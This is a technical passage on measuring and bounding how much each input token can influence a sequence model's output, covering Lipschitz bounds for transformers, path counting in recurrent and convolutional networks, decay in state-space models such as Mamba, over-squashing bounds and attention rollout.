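for M selected tokens, where W limits the norms of the weight matrices, γ limits the norms of the input vectors, and √d is the number that divides the scores. They suggest W = 2 and γ = 1 as typical of BERT. With d = 64 and M = 32, this gives a constant of 34 for one layer, and 34¹² (about 2 × 10¹⁸) for twelve. Even these figures are probably too low, because γ = 1 describes the word embeddings before normalisation. Castin and colleagues found vectors with an average size of about 15.5 at the entrance to BERT's first attention layer. With γ = 15.5, the formula gives about 7,700 for a single layer.

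### Why multiplying over layers exaggerates

Multiplying two steps' constants overstates their combined effect when the steps stretch most in different directions, as in the earlier example of steps that triple one coordinate and halve the other. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with known constants, describes the resulting estimates as typically far too pessimistic. Calculating the smallest constant exactly is NP-hard (*Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, 2026), so no known method can do it efficiently for every large network.

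Using one *c* for all steps adds a further error. Suppose the first step multiplies its input by 0.1 and the second by 10, so that together they leave every change as it was. The smallest *c* that covers both steps is 10, and the path has two edges, so the absolute influence is 10² = 100. Giving each connection its own strength, as some refinements for attention models do, would give the correct value, 1, here.

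Rescaling a network's weights can produce such a pair of steps without changing what the network computes. Suppose a hidden unit applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Multiplying all the weights into the unit by 10 makes its value ten times larger, and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 restores the original output. If both weights were 1 before, *c* rises from 1 to 10 and δ from 1 to 100. With a factor of 1,000, δ rises to a million. The output is the same for every input, so δ depends on the choice of weights as well as on the function they compute.

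Rescaling can also change relative influence, unless all the paths have the same length. If every step in the five-token graph of the previous section adds its two arguments and halves the sum, then *c* = 0.5, token 1 has a relative influence of 1/4, and token 3 has 1/8. This order is right, because the output changes by a quarter of any change in token 1 and by an eighth of any change in token 3. Multiplying the values of nodes A and B by 10, and dividing by 10 wherever later steps use them, leaves the function unchanged but raises *c* to 5. The relative influence of token 1 then drops to 1/13, and that of token 3 rises to 5/13.

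Residual connections also inflate the product. If a layer adds h(x) to a copy of x, and h has the constant L, the usual constant for the layer is 1 + L, as in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026). This allows for the case in which the change in h(x) adds to the change in x, but the two can also partly cancel. If h(x) = −x/2, for example, the layer halves every change, while the formula gives 1.5. After 24 such layers, the bound on magnification is nearly 17,000, but the actual change has shrunk to less than a ten-millionth of its original size.

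### Building and training transformers with small constants

Ordinary transformers have either no smoothness constant or an enormous one, so some researchers change the design. Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between the two transformed vectors. A very distant token then receives almost no weight, so its distance can no longer make the output unstable. The layer has a finite constant on unbounded inputs, provided that it uses the same matrix to transform both vectors. The constant still depends on the length of the text, according to the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), but no longer on the size of the inputs. *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* presents a design whose constant is 1 for changes at the position being updated, however long the context is, and finite for changes to the context itself.

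On a small character-level language task, the distance-based layer of Kim and colleagues performed about as well as standard attention, with a best test loss of 1.008 compared with 1.017. When they also divided each attention layer by its bound, so that attention could not magnify changes, the model needed 16 layers to reach a loss of 1.029, whereas standard attention did better than that with six.

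In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) controlled the constant of the entire network throughout training. They modified attention and the residual connections, removed layer normalisation, and limited the norms of the weight matrices after each training step. They then added and multiplied the components' constants to get a bound for the whole model.

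| Training text | Parameters | Bound on the whole model | Accuracy in predicting the next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shakespeare | 2 million | below 2 | 60% |
| Web text | 145 million | below 10 | 21.2% |
| Web text | 145 million | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.4% |
| Web text, ordinary training | 145 million | none | 39.4% |

A small bound was possible, but it reduced accuracy on web text by nearly half. The model that matched ordinary training also had limited weights, yet its bound is useless as an estimate of sensitivity. Other measurements suggest that this model operates far from its worst case. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest number in its internal representations was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model. The model may be quite smooth, but multiplying constants cannot show this.

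A classifier with a smaller bound can also be more accurate on altered inputs. Newhouse and colleagues compared two simple image classifiers that were both right about 45% of the time, one with a bound of 15.2 and the other with a bound of 7,618.8. When they altered the images to cause errors, the first classifier kept more of its accuracy. They trained the two with different methods, so the bound may not be the only reason.

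### What a finite bound can rule out

A finite bound can prove that a change is too small to matter. Brau and colleagues describe the standard certificate for a classifier, which also applies to a language model's choice of its most probable next token. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest. If L is the Lipschitz constant from the input to the scores, the top choice cannot change as long as the input moves by less than

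margin / (√2 · L)

With a margin of 3 and L = 2, this distance is 1.06. Two orthogonal embeddings of norm 1 are 1.41 apart, so the certificate would not cover replacing one with the other. Covering that replacement would require a margin above 4, or above 20 if L = 10.

Absolute influence can provide the same kind of guarantee for individual tokens. Suppose the output is the margin between the top two scores. If the bound for a replacement is smaller than this margin, that replacement cannot make the second choice overtake the first. An auditor could use this to dismiss a token without running the model again. If the bound for one replacement is 0.2 and another replacement moves the output by 1 in an experiment, the second effect must be larger. Comparing two bounds alone does not establish which token matters more.

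As Brau and colleagues stress, a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. To be useful, it also needs a reasonably small constant. For the accurate web-text model of Newhouse and colleagues, a bound of 10²⁶⁴ and a margin of 10 would certify changes of up to about 10⁻²⁶³. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the certificate would not cover any change a computer could make to an embedding at that precision.

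## Recurrent, tree and state-space models: influence along one or a few paths

In a recurrent network that reads from left to right, every token has exactly one path to the output. Its absolute influence is the smoothness constant c raised to a power determined by the token's position. As in the five-token graph, the earliest tokens have the most influence when c is above 1, and the last token has the most when c is below 1. State-space models have a similar chain of steps, but the analyst can calculate how much each step shrinks the influence of earlier tokens instead of using one worst-case constant for every step.

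### A single chain

Ram and colleagues write a recurrent network with four tokens as

g( g( g(e₁, e₂), e₃ ), e₄ )

The first step combines tokens 1 and 2, and every later step adds one more token. In an input of L tokens, tokens 1 and 2 both have paths of L − 1 edges, token 3 has a path of L − 2 edges, and the last token has a path of one edge. Therefore

δ₁ = c^(L−1)  δᵢ = c^(L−i+1) for every later token i

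The total contains c^k once for each k from 1 to L − 1, and the largest term a second time:

c^(L−1) + (c + c² + … + c^(L−1)) = (2c^L − c^(L−1) − c) / (c − 1)

Dividing δ₁ by this total gives

β₁ = (c^L − c^(L−1)) / (2c^L − c^(L−1) − c)

Ram and colleagues end the denominator with −1 instead of −c, which is a mistake. In an input of two tokens, each token has a path of one edge, so each must have a relative influence of 1/2. The formula above gives 1/2 for every c, but theirs gives c/(2c + 1), or 2/5 at c = 2. The difference becomes negligible in long inputs when c is above 1.

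In that case, the first token's relative influence tends to (c − 1)/(2c − 1) as the input gets longer, which is 1/3 at c = 2 and 1/12 at c = 1.1. Ram and colleagues describe it as close to 1/2 for long inputs, but this also requires a large c (the limit is 9/19 at c = 10). When c is below 1, the last token has the largest relative influence, which tends to 1 − c as the input gets longer, or a tenth of the total at c = 0.9.

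Small differences in c have large effects over long distances. A token 100 places before the last one has 0.000027 times the last token's absolute influence if c = 0.9, and about 13,800 times if c = 1.1.

Using a single constant for every edge can also rank the tokens in the wrong order, as it did in the rescaled five-token graph. A recurrent network applies the matrix W once to each embedding and U at every later step. Suppose W can multiply a vector's length by up to 2, U by up to 0.9, and the nonlinear function never magnifies a change. With separate constants, the bound for the token 100 places back is 2 × 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00005, and the last token has the largest bound. A single constant has to be 2 to cover both matrices, which raises the bound for the same token to 2¹⁰¹, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and gives the earliest tokens the largest bounds.

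The result also depends on how the analyst draws the first step. Many recurrent networks start from an initial hidden state, so token 1 has its own step and a path of L edges. Its relative influence then tends to 1 − 1/c, which is 1/2 instead of 1/3 when c = 2.

### Two chains, trees and convolutions

A bidirectional network runs one chain from left to right and another from right to left, and the read-out uses both results. Most tokens have one path of L − i + 1 edges and another of i edges, so

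δᵢ = c^(L−i+1) + cⁱ

Tokens near the middle have the least influence whether c is above or below 1. In long inputs, the largest relative influence is half that of the single chain. It is 1/6 at c = 2 and gets close to 1/4 only when c is large. Ram and colleagues give the largest absolute influence as c^(L−1) + c, which is the value for the first and last tokens, but when c is above 1 the second token has slightly more, c^(L−1) + c².

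A balanced tree combines tokens in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on. If L is a power of two, every token has one path of log₂ L edges, and every token has a relative influence of 1/L. The absolute influence is

c^(log₂ L) = L^(log₂ c)

Ram and colleagues call this linear in L, but it is linear only at c = 2. At c = 4 it grows with the square of L, and when c is below 1 it shrinks. For 1,024 tokens and c = 1.1, the three designs compare as follows:

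| Design | Longest path | Largest δ | Largest β |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 1,023 edges | 2 × 10⁴² | 0.083 |
| Two chains | 1,023 edges | 2 × 10⁴² | 0.042 |
| Balanced tree | 10 edges | 2.6 | 0.001 |

Some tree networks follow the grammatical structure of each sentence instead of a fixed pattern, so their values vary from sentence to sentence. For example, if every phrase attaches to the right of everything before it, the tree is the same as the single chain.

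A convolutional network applies one function to every short window of neighbouring tokens. Pooling then merges neighbouring results, for instance by averaging them, which shortens the sequence. In an example by Ram and colleagues, seven tokens feed three nodes:

g(e₁, e₂, e₃)  g(e₃, e₄, e₅)  g(e₅, e₆, e₇)

Tokens 3 and 5 each belong to two windows, so each has two paths, while the other tokens have one. Every path has one edge, so c cancels out of the relative influence, which is 2/9 for each of tokens 3 and 5 and 1/9 for each of the others.

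The number of convolution and pooling rounds grows with the logarithm of L. With windows of three and pooling over pairs, a node away from the ends feeds two nodes in the next round, so a token has 32 paths after five rounds and δ is (2c)⁵. Ram and colleagues conclude that δ grows like c^(log L), which leaves out the number of paths. Counting the paths adds a factor of 2 per round, which multiplies their estimate by a factor proportional to L.

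Some networks pool by keeping only the largest value in each group. Drawing only the edges that carry those values gives a smaller graph, but replacing a token may change which values are largest. The sensitivity bound covers such a replacement only if the graph includes all the edges.

### How a state-space model keeps and loses information

A state-space model also carries a running state from token to token, but it updates the state by multiplication and addition, with no nonlinear function in between. For a single number h in the state, the update and the output are

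hₜ = aₜ · hₜ₋₁ + bₜ · xₜ  yₜ = rₜ · hₜ

The decay factor aₜ determines how much of the old state survives, the write factor bₜ how strongly the new token enters, and the read factor rₜ how much the state contributes to the output. If we hold these factors fixed, the effect of token *s* on the output at position *t* is

rₜ · (aₛ₊₁ · aₛ₊₂ · … · aₜ) · bₛ

This product replaces c^|P|. The state contains many such numbers, each with its own decay factor, so a token has several parallel paths through one layer.

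In S4, an early model of this type, the decay factors are the same at every step. Mamba, its best-known successor, computes them from the current token. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes how each token determines a step size Δₜ, which gives a decay factor of e^(−λΔₜ), where λ is a learned rate. The step size also multiplies the write factor. A large step size nearly erases the old state and gives priority to the new token, while a step size near zero preserves the old state and records almost nothing of the new token.

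Multiplying the decay factors adds up the step sizes in the exponent:

aₛ₊₁ · … · aₜ = e^(−λ(Δₛ₊₁ + … + Δₜ))

With λ = 1, 37% of an earlier contribution remains in the state after a hundred tokens with step sizes of 0.01 each, but only 0.005% remains if the step sizes are 0.1. A single token with a step size of 5 leaves less than 1%.

The product of the later decay factors also limits the effect of replacing a token, at least within one layer. The new token may change its own decay factor and so erase or preserve part of the earlier state. But if the later inputs to the layer stay the same, so do the later decay factors, and they shrink the whole difference in the state at the same rate, however large it is. Mamba complicates this slightly with a short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens. In a stack of layers, replacing a token also changes the later inputs to the upper layers.

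### Exponential decay with distance

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models*, proved that the derivative of an output with respect to an earlier input falls at least exponentially with distance. For one state-space layer and positions s < t,

| ∂yₜ / ∂xₛ | ≤ K · e^(−κ(t−s))

where K is a constant and κ is proportional to the logarithm of 1/a_max, with a_max the largest decay factor at any step. The theorem has three conditions:

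- The inputs come from a closed and bounded set.
- The layer's factors change smoothly with the input.
- Every decay factor lies strictly between 0 and 1, and each number in the state decays separately.

The factors at each step may depend on the input at that step but on nothing else. S4, Mamba and several related designs, including some whose decay factors vary from token to token, meet these conditions.

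Exponential decay can be fast or slow, so the theorem alone does not determine how far back a model can remember. A decay factor of 0.9 halves a contribution about every 7 tokens, a factor of 0.999 every 693, and a factor of 0.99999 every 69,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Mamba can slow the decay by using factors close to 1, though its usual starting values for λ encourage faster forgetting. When they measured the derivatives in Mamba models of several sizes, the logarithm of the derivatives fell roughly linearly with distance, both before and throughout training. This suggests that the bias toward recent tokens comes from the design and not only from patterns in the training text.

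They also tested retrieval by placing a false statement somewhere in a long document and asking the model to find it. The statement was false so that the model could not answer from general knowledge. Mistral-7B, a transformer, was about equally accurate wherever the statement appeared. Mamba-Codestral-7B was more accurate when the statement was near the end than when it was near the beginning.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to read small images as sequences of 1,024 pixels and classify them after the last pixel. They then added random noise to the first or last 32 pixels, which form the top or bottom row. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

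| Model | Accuracy without noise | Noise in first 32 | Noise in last 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 65.8% | 12.6% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 46.6% | 15.0% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 56.9% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 44.7% | 53.5% |

Mamba, RWKV and H3, which Wang and colleagues all class as state-space models, were more sensitive to the bottom row of a picture than to the top row. The bottom row is rarely much more informative, so the content probably doesn't explain the gap. Part of Mamba's drop may still come from noisy pixels erasing what the state held about the rest of the picture, rather than from the model relying on the bottom row.

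Stacking layers gives a token more paths, because its contribution can move up to the next layer at any position along the way. Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, bounds the sum over these paths for a stack of N Mamba layers in which influence decays exponentially at every layer. The bound is proportional to

(1 + d)^(N−1) · e^(−κd)

at distance d. The exponential wins eventually, but for 48 layers and κ = 0.1 the expression keeps growing up to a distance of 469 tokens. The single-layer result therefore does not prove that a deep model favours the most recent tokens at every distance.

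Wang and colleagues found that, with contexts of 8,192 tokens, deeper Mamba models did better than shallower ones with a similar number of parameters, but the gains levelled off and then reversed as depth increased. They attribute the decline to smoothing, in which each layer computes something like a running average and so makes the representations of different tokens increasingly alike.

To remedy this, they fixed one decay factor at 1, to preserve the past, and another at 0, to keep the current token separate. They trained small models to recall the value paired with a given key in a list of 256 pairs. Ordinary Mamba was right 36.0% of the time with two layers and 33.5% with four. With both factors fixed, the four-layer model was right 81.6% of the time. A factor of exactly 1 violates the theorem's third condition, so the proof of exponential decay no longer applies.

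### Which tokens survive

A few slowly decaying parts of the state can preserve information about early tokens even if most of the state decays quickly. *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba* (Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues, 2025) tested Falcon Mamba 7B on lists of up to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", by asking for the last word of one of them. The model was most accurate for statements at the beginning and end of the list and least accurate for those in the middle.

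To find the source of the early advantage, they multiplied the decay factors of each channel (one component of the layer's input, with its own set of state numbers) over the whole context. They selected channels in which more than 70% of these products were at least 0.7. These channels were concentrated in a few layers. Setting their decay factors to zero at the first statement sharply reduced recall of that statement, while doing the same to an equal number of random channels had little effect. The intervention confirmed that, in this case, the channels with large products mattered for recall. But the lists were short, so the result doesn't conflict with the poor retrieval of early statements from long documents.

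How much a model retains about a token depends on the token's content as well as its distance. *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders* (2025) trained networks to reconstruct the input text from Mamba's hidden states. The reconstructions lost much more information about mathematical tokens, names of organisations and non-standard English dialects than about other text. A score based only on position would miss these differences.

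### Slower than exponential decay

Influence can fall more slowly if the decay factors approach 1 as the text gets longer. For example, a running average multiplies the old state by 1 − 1/t at step *t* and adds xₜ/t, so every token so far has a weight of 1/t. *WaveSSM* (Solozabal, Bojkovic and colleagues, 2026) describes state-space models that weight the whole past uniformly. According to Wang and colleagues, S4 and Mamba took their starting matrix from the same theory but omitted the factor 1/t, which leaves an exponential preference for recent inputs.

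Sessa, the design that Horbatko proposes, slows the decay by adding paths instead. Each layer first computes a signal fₜ with ordinary causal attention. It then adds a weighted average of all its own earlier outputs:

sₜ = fₜ + γₜ · (αₜ,₀ s₀ + αₜ,₁ s₁ + … + αₜ,ₜ₋₁ sₜ₋₁)

The weights α come from a second attention computation and sum to one, and γₜ lies between −1 and 1. Every output feeds every later output directly, so a contribution can reach a position d steps later by any of 2^(d−1) paths, or about 6 × 10²⁹ for d = 100. Each path has a tiny weight, but their combined effect can be substantial.

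Horbatko proves that, with the weights fixed, the effect of a change in f at distance d is at most a constant times

d^(−(1 − γA))

The proof assumes that no attention weight at step *t* exceeds A/t, that |γₜ| never exceeds γ, and that γA is less than 1. The first assumption spreads attention thinly over the past. Since the *t* weights add up to one, A must be at least 1. If some positions receive twice the average weight, A is at least 2 and γ must be below 1/2. When the weights depend on the input, the bound gains a logarithmic factor and needs further assumptions.

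Horbatko also derives the exact effect for perfectly even weights and a constant γ. With γ = 0.5, a change in f at the first position has an effect of 0.056 at distance 100 and 0.0056 at distance 10,000. At distance 100, the direct path contributes 0.005, so the indirect paths supply about nine tenths of the effect. In a chain with a decay factor of 0.9, the effect at that distance would be 0.000027.

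The advantage is much smaller for tokens that appear later. For a change at position 1,000, the same formula gives an effect of about 0.0005 at distance 100, because each new output already averages over a thousand earlier ones. The proved rate describes how the effect of one fixed position declines, but gives little information about its initial size.

Horbatko compares Sessa with a Mamba model that cannot "freeze time", meaning that its average step size stays above some positive value on every relevant stretch of text. Influence then decays exponentially at a definite rate. If Mamba's step sizes can instead fall close to zero, it can preserve a token for as long as needed. The theorem of Wang and colleagues still applies because the step sizes are always positive, but a decay factor of 0.99999 per token leaves 99% of a contribution after 1,000 tokens. The comparison of Sessa with transformers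 likewise assumes that attention is spread thinly, which dilutes each token's influence.

Under these conditions, Horbatko proves that some deep Sessa networks can keep a chosen token's influence constant, or even increase it, as distance grows, while the other two designs cannot. The proof may construct a different network for each token position and text length, and it does not show that training will find such a network.

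### An influence score from the same products

The decay factors can also be used to score the tokens of an actual input. In *X-VMamba*, Mabrok and Zafari (2025) first defined a token's influence as the size of its path to the final state, which is the write factor times all the later decay factors. On images, this score was concentrated almost entirely in the corners, where the model's scans start and end. They considered this an artefact because their image classifiers average the outputs at all positions rather than reading only the final state.

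Their revised score adds up a token's effects on its own output and on every later one:

score(s) = Σ over t ≥ s of ‖ Cₜ · (product of the decay matrices between s and t) · Bₛ ‖

B and C are the matrix versions of the write and read factors. This is absolute influence with measured factors instead of powers of c, and every output as a sink. A single backward sweep computes it for all tokens. Like δ, it adds magnitudes, so it ignores cancellation. It also treats the factors as fixed, although replacing a token would change them.

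Summing a token's influence over every output can reverse the ranking of tokens by their influence on the final output. Suppose all the decay factors are 0.9 and the write and read factors are 1. The last token affects only the final output, for a total of 1. A token with a hundred others after it has a total of nearly 10, but its effect on the final output is only 0.000027. The sum makes sense for a classifier that averages all the outputs, but next-word prediction depends on the final output, so the sum ranks these two tokens in the wrong order for that task.

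*Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) applied the summed score to three Mamba language models. Prompt tokens scored higher than generated tokens, with late-to-early ratios between 0.75 and 0.97. Earlier tokens have more outputs after them, so they could score higher without being more important.

They nevertheless conclude that tokens at the end of the context have the most influence on the next word, and advise users to put critical instructions last. Their evidence is that prompts with the critical information at the end had a higher average score than prompts with it at the beginning (282 compared with 254 in one model). These averages cover all the tokens in differently worded prompts, so they do not show which tokens were responsible. Wang and colleagues' retrieval experiment supports the advice more directly.

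The published algorithm also mistakenly uses the write matrix before multiplication by the step size. A token with a step size near zero adds almost nothing to the state, but it can still receive a high score. None of the six experiments compares the scores with the change in the model's output after replacing a token, so they could not have revealed this error.

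## Attention models: influence along many paths

In a transformer, every path from a token to the output has the same length, one edge per layer. The smoothness constant therefore cancels out of relative influence, which depends only on the number of paths. With a causal mask, the first token has the most paths and the last token has only one. But the attention weights at each position sum to one, so a text with more paths also has weaker paths. Weighting each path by its attention weights can change how the tokens rank.

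### Counting the paths

Suppose first that there is no causal mask, so every position feeds every position in the next layer, and the read-out uses one position after M layers. A path can pass through any of the L positions after each layer except the last. Every token therefore has L^(M−1) paths of M edges each:

δᵢ = L^(M−1) · c^M  βᵢ = 1/L

Ram and colleagues get the same relative influence, but their absolute influence is L^(M+1) · c^(M+1) because their proof adds a final node that all positions feed into and then counts L times too many paths. Equal bounds do not imply equal effects, so their conclusion that the output is equally sensitive to all tokens does not follow. A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so weights of 0.9 and 0.000001 each count as one edge.

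Sparse attention can give tokens unequal influence. If each position attends to only K positions, no token can have a relative influence above 1/K. Every first-layer representation has at least K incoming edges, and at most one of them comes from any given token, so at most 1/K of the paths start at that token. A token comes closest to this limit when every position attends to it. If no other position attends to it, it has no path to the output unless it is the last token. With 1,000 tokens and K = 10, relative influence can range from 0 to 10%, whereas full attention gives every token 0.1%.

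A causal mask removes every edge that leads to an earlier position. A path from token *i* to the read-out at position L passes through M − 1 positions on the way. Each can be any position from *i* to L, as long as the path never moves backwards. The number of such paths is

C(L − i + M − 1, M − 1)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. With four tokens and three layers, token 3 has three paths, because the two positions in between can be 3 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 4. The other tokens follow in the same way:

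| Token | Paths | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 50% |
| 2 | 6 | 30% |
| 3 | 3 | 15% |
| 4 | 1 | 5% |

All the tokens together have C(L + M − 1, M) paths. Dividing the first token's paths by this total gives

β₁ = M / (L + M − 1)

In a causal attention model with 1,000 tokens and 32 layers, about 6 × 10⁶⁰ paths lead from the input tokens to the last position. The first token is the starting point of 32/1,031 of these paths, or 3.1%, compared with an equal share of 0.1%. About 96% of the paths start at one of the first 100 tokens.

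The largest relative influence, M/(L + M − 1), tends to 1 as the number of layers M grows with the text length L fixed, but it tends to 0 as L grows with M fixed. Ram and colleagues remark that it tends to 1 as L or M grows, which is wrong for L. It would take 999 layers for the first token of a 1,000-token text to reach a relative influence of one half. The extra final node in their proof acts like one more layer, so their read-out gives (M + 1)/(L + M), which has the same limits and equals 3.2% for 1,000 tokens and 32 layers.

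In the earlier example with three tokens and two causal layers, drawing the residual connection as a separate edge changes the path counts from three, two and one to five, four and four. The first token's relative influence falls from 50% to 38%. Under either convention, these numbers depend only on the text's length and the model's depth, so they are the same even for a model with random parameters.

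### The over-squashing bound

Absolute influence assigns the same constant c to every edge, as if each position could attend fully to every token at once. With 1,000 tokens, 32 layers and no causal mask, there are 10⁹³ full-strength paths per token. If attention is even, however, each edge has a weight of 1/1,000 and each path a weight of 10⁻⁹⁶. The 10⁹³ paths from one token then have a combined weight of 1/1,000, so the weights exactly cancel the growth in the number of paths.

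Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, derived a bound that includes these weights. They wanted to study over-squashing, the loss of information that occurs when a network has to compress many inputs into one vector of fixed size. Write vⱼ for the representation at position *j*, α(j, i) for the attention weight that position *j* places on position *i*, and ψ for the feedforward network. A layer then computes

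zⱼ = vⱼ + Σ α(j, i) · norm(vᵢ), summed over i ≤ j

vⱼ′ = zⱼ + ψ( norm(zⱼ) )

To keep the result simple, Barbero and colleagues treat the attention weights as constants and each normalisation as division by a fixed number: s₁ before attention, s₂ before the feedforward network and s₃ at the end of the model. They then derive the bound in three steps.

- If vᵢ moves by a small distance d, zⱼ moves by at most a(j, i) · d, where a(j, i) is α(j, i)/s₁, plus 1 for the residual connection if *i* and *j* are the same position.
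- The second line of the layer magnifies this movement by at most 1 + σ/s₂, where σ is the Lipschitz constant of ψ.
- The chain rule and the triangle inequality then combine these single-layer limits into a sum over paths, as before.

Writing y for the final representation at the last position, the result is

‖∂y/∂eᵢ‖ ≤ C · Σ over paths from token i of (product of the edge weights a along the path)

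with C = (1 + σ/s₂)^M / s₃. The paper's two statements of the theorem define the edge weight in other ways, but the proof leads to this one. The argument resembles the proof of the bound by Ram and colleagues, with a separate weight for each edge and a derivative in place of a full replacement.

The weights of the edges into any position add up to 1 + 1/s₁, so the path weights of all the tokens add up to (1 + 1/s₁)^M, regardless of the text's length or how attention is distributed. Adding tokens lowers the average bound per token, even though it increases the number of paths.

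The most important simplification is to hold the attention weights fixed when differentiating. In the earlier example, where a position attends equally to the numbers *s*, −*s* and 0, the derivative of the output with respect to the position's own number is 67 when *s* = 10. Holding the weights fixed gives only 1/3, so the formula is not a valid bound for that layer.

Barbero and colleagues point out that the simplification is not essential, since one could also differentiate the attention weights, which would give a more complicated formula. The paths would stay the same, and if the representations are bounded, an edge between two different positions would still be proportional to its attention weight, though with a much larger constant. But the edge from a position to itself would gain a term that might not be small even when its attention weight is, because changing a position's vector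 changes all of its attention scores.

### Several attention heads

Transformer layers run many attention computations, called heads, side by side. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, extended the bound to H heads. They left out the normalisation and kept the attention weights fixed, but included the matrices that transform the vectors. If *w* is the norm of the layer's output matrix times the largest norm among the heads' value matrices, the edge weight is

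a(j, i) = w · ( α₁(j, i) + … + α_H(j, i) ), plus 1 if i = j

and each layer contributes another factor of at most 1 + σ. Their theorem prints the residual term as 1/H, but in the proof it appears once for each head, so it adds up to 1.

With several heads, the edge weights into a position add up to wH + 1, so the bounds for all the tokens add up to ((1 + σ)(wH + 1))^M. With 32 heads, 32 layers and w = σ = 1, this is 66³², or about 10⁵⁸. The attention weights remove the growth from counting paths, but the constants still multiply from layer to layer. The bound is therefore little better than absolute influence as a numerical limit on a token's effect. It is mainly useful for comparing tokens or attention patterns while the constants stay the same.

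### Where the idea came from

The same measures appeared earlier in research on graph neural networks. These networks compute a vector for each node of a given graph, such as a person in a social network, by repeatedly combining the node's vector with those of its neighbours. A causal transformer does something similar on a graph that connects every position to all earlier ones. The main difference is that the transformer calculates the strength of each connection from the tokens.

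*Representation Learning on Graphs with Jumping Knowledge Networks* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2018) defines an absolute and a relative measure of influence for such networks. The influence score of node *y* on node *x* is the sum of the absolute values of all entries in the Jacobian of *x*'s final vector with respect to *y*'s input. Dividing these scores by their total over all nodes gives the influence distribution of *x*. The two measures correspond to δ and β, but they use derivatives at the current input instead of a constant that covers every input.

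Xu and colleagues then connected influence to random walks. Suppose each layer averages a node's vector with those of its neighbours, multiplies the result by a matrix and applies a ReLU. If every path through the network is equally likely to be active, the expected influence distribution after *k* layers is the distribution of where a *k*-step random walk from *x* ends. At each step, the walk is equally likely to stay where it is or move to any given neighbour. In a densely connected part of the graph, the walk can soon be almost anywhere, so the final vector contains little about any particular node. In a part that resembles a tree, the same number of steps covers only a small area.

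The assumption about active paths is strong, but heat maps of influence in trained networks looked similar to those of random walks. Networks with residual connections resembled "lazy" walks, which are more likely to stay where they are.

Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers through the Lens of Graph Neural Networks*, reviews the later bounds on over-squashing and applies them to transformers. Topping and colleagues proved one in 2022 for two nodes *i* and *s* that are exactly *r* edges apart:

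‖∂hᵢ/∂xₛ‖ ≤ (pq)^r · (A^r)ᵢₛ

Here hᵢ is node *i*'s vector after *r* layers, and xₛ is node *s*'s input. p and q are upper bounds on the slopes of the functions that update a node and process its neighbours. A is the matrix of edge weights, and the entry of its *r*-th power for *i* and *s* is the sum of the products of the weights along each path of *r* edges from *s* to *i*.

Such a bound shows how a bottleneck can suppress influence even over short distances. Suppose a single edge joins two fully connected groups of 20 nodes, and each node averages over itself and its neighbours at every layer. If two nodes are in different groups and neither is an end of the joining edge, they are three edges apart and have only one path of that length between them. Its weight is 1/20 × 1/21 × 1/21, or about 0.0001. After three layers, the paths between two nodes in the same group have a combined weight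 of about 0.05, more than 400 times as much.

In 2023, Di Giovanni and colleagues added a separate term for a node's own vector, which replaces A with a weighted sum of A and the identity matrix. Lee's version of their formula doesn't raise this sum to a power, which the bound requires when there is more than one layer. Barbero and colleagues' 2024 edge weight has the same form, with attention in place of the fixed graph and the residual connection in place of the identity.

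Lee notes that researchers almost never calculate these Jacobian bounds for large graphs. They usually rely on measures of connectivity that take less computation, such as the average time a random walk takes to get from one node to another and back.

### Attention rollout

Attention rollout is a simpler score that uses only the attention weights. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) because attention weights in higher layers apply to positions whose vectors already mix information from many tokens. A large weight on position 5 in layer 6 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that token 5 is important.

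To trace the weights back to the tokens, they first average the heads in each layer, which gives a matrix A with one row for each attending position. They mix this matrix equally with the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection, and then multiply the layers together:

rollout = ( ½A_M + ½I ) · … · ( ½A₁ + ½I )

The entry in row *j* and column *i* is the sum of the products of the edge weights along each path from token *i* to position *j*. Each row sums to one, so its entries can serve as the tokens' shares of influence on that position.

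A small example shows how much the residual connection matters. Take three tokens and two causal layers, and let each position spread its attention evenly over the positions it can see. If we leave out the residual connection for now, the edges into positions 1, 2 and 3 have weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3. Token 1 has three paths to position 3, through positions 1, 2 and 3 of the first layer, and their weights add up to

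1 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 11/18

Token 2 has the second and third of these routes, for a total of 5/18, and token 3 has only the third, for 2/18. These are also the chances that a random walk from position 3 ends at each token after two steps, if at each step it chooses evenly among the current position and all earlier ones. Mixing in the identity matrix changes the values for tokens 1, 2 and 3 to 23/72, 17/72 and 32/72.

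| Score | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of paths | 50% | 33% | 17% |
| Attention without the residual connection | 61% | 28% | 11% |
| Attention rollout | 32% | 24% | 44% |

The last token goes from the smallest share to the largest because rollout assumes that half of its vector stays in place at each layer. In a real layer, the attention output may be much larger or smaller than the vector that the residual connection copies. Rollout also leaves out the value matrices, the feedforward networks and any cancellation between paths. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore uses "influence" only for what the product of matrices describes, not for actual changes in a model's hidden states.

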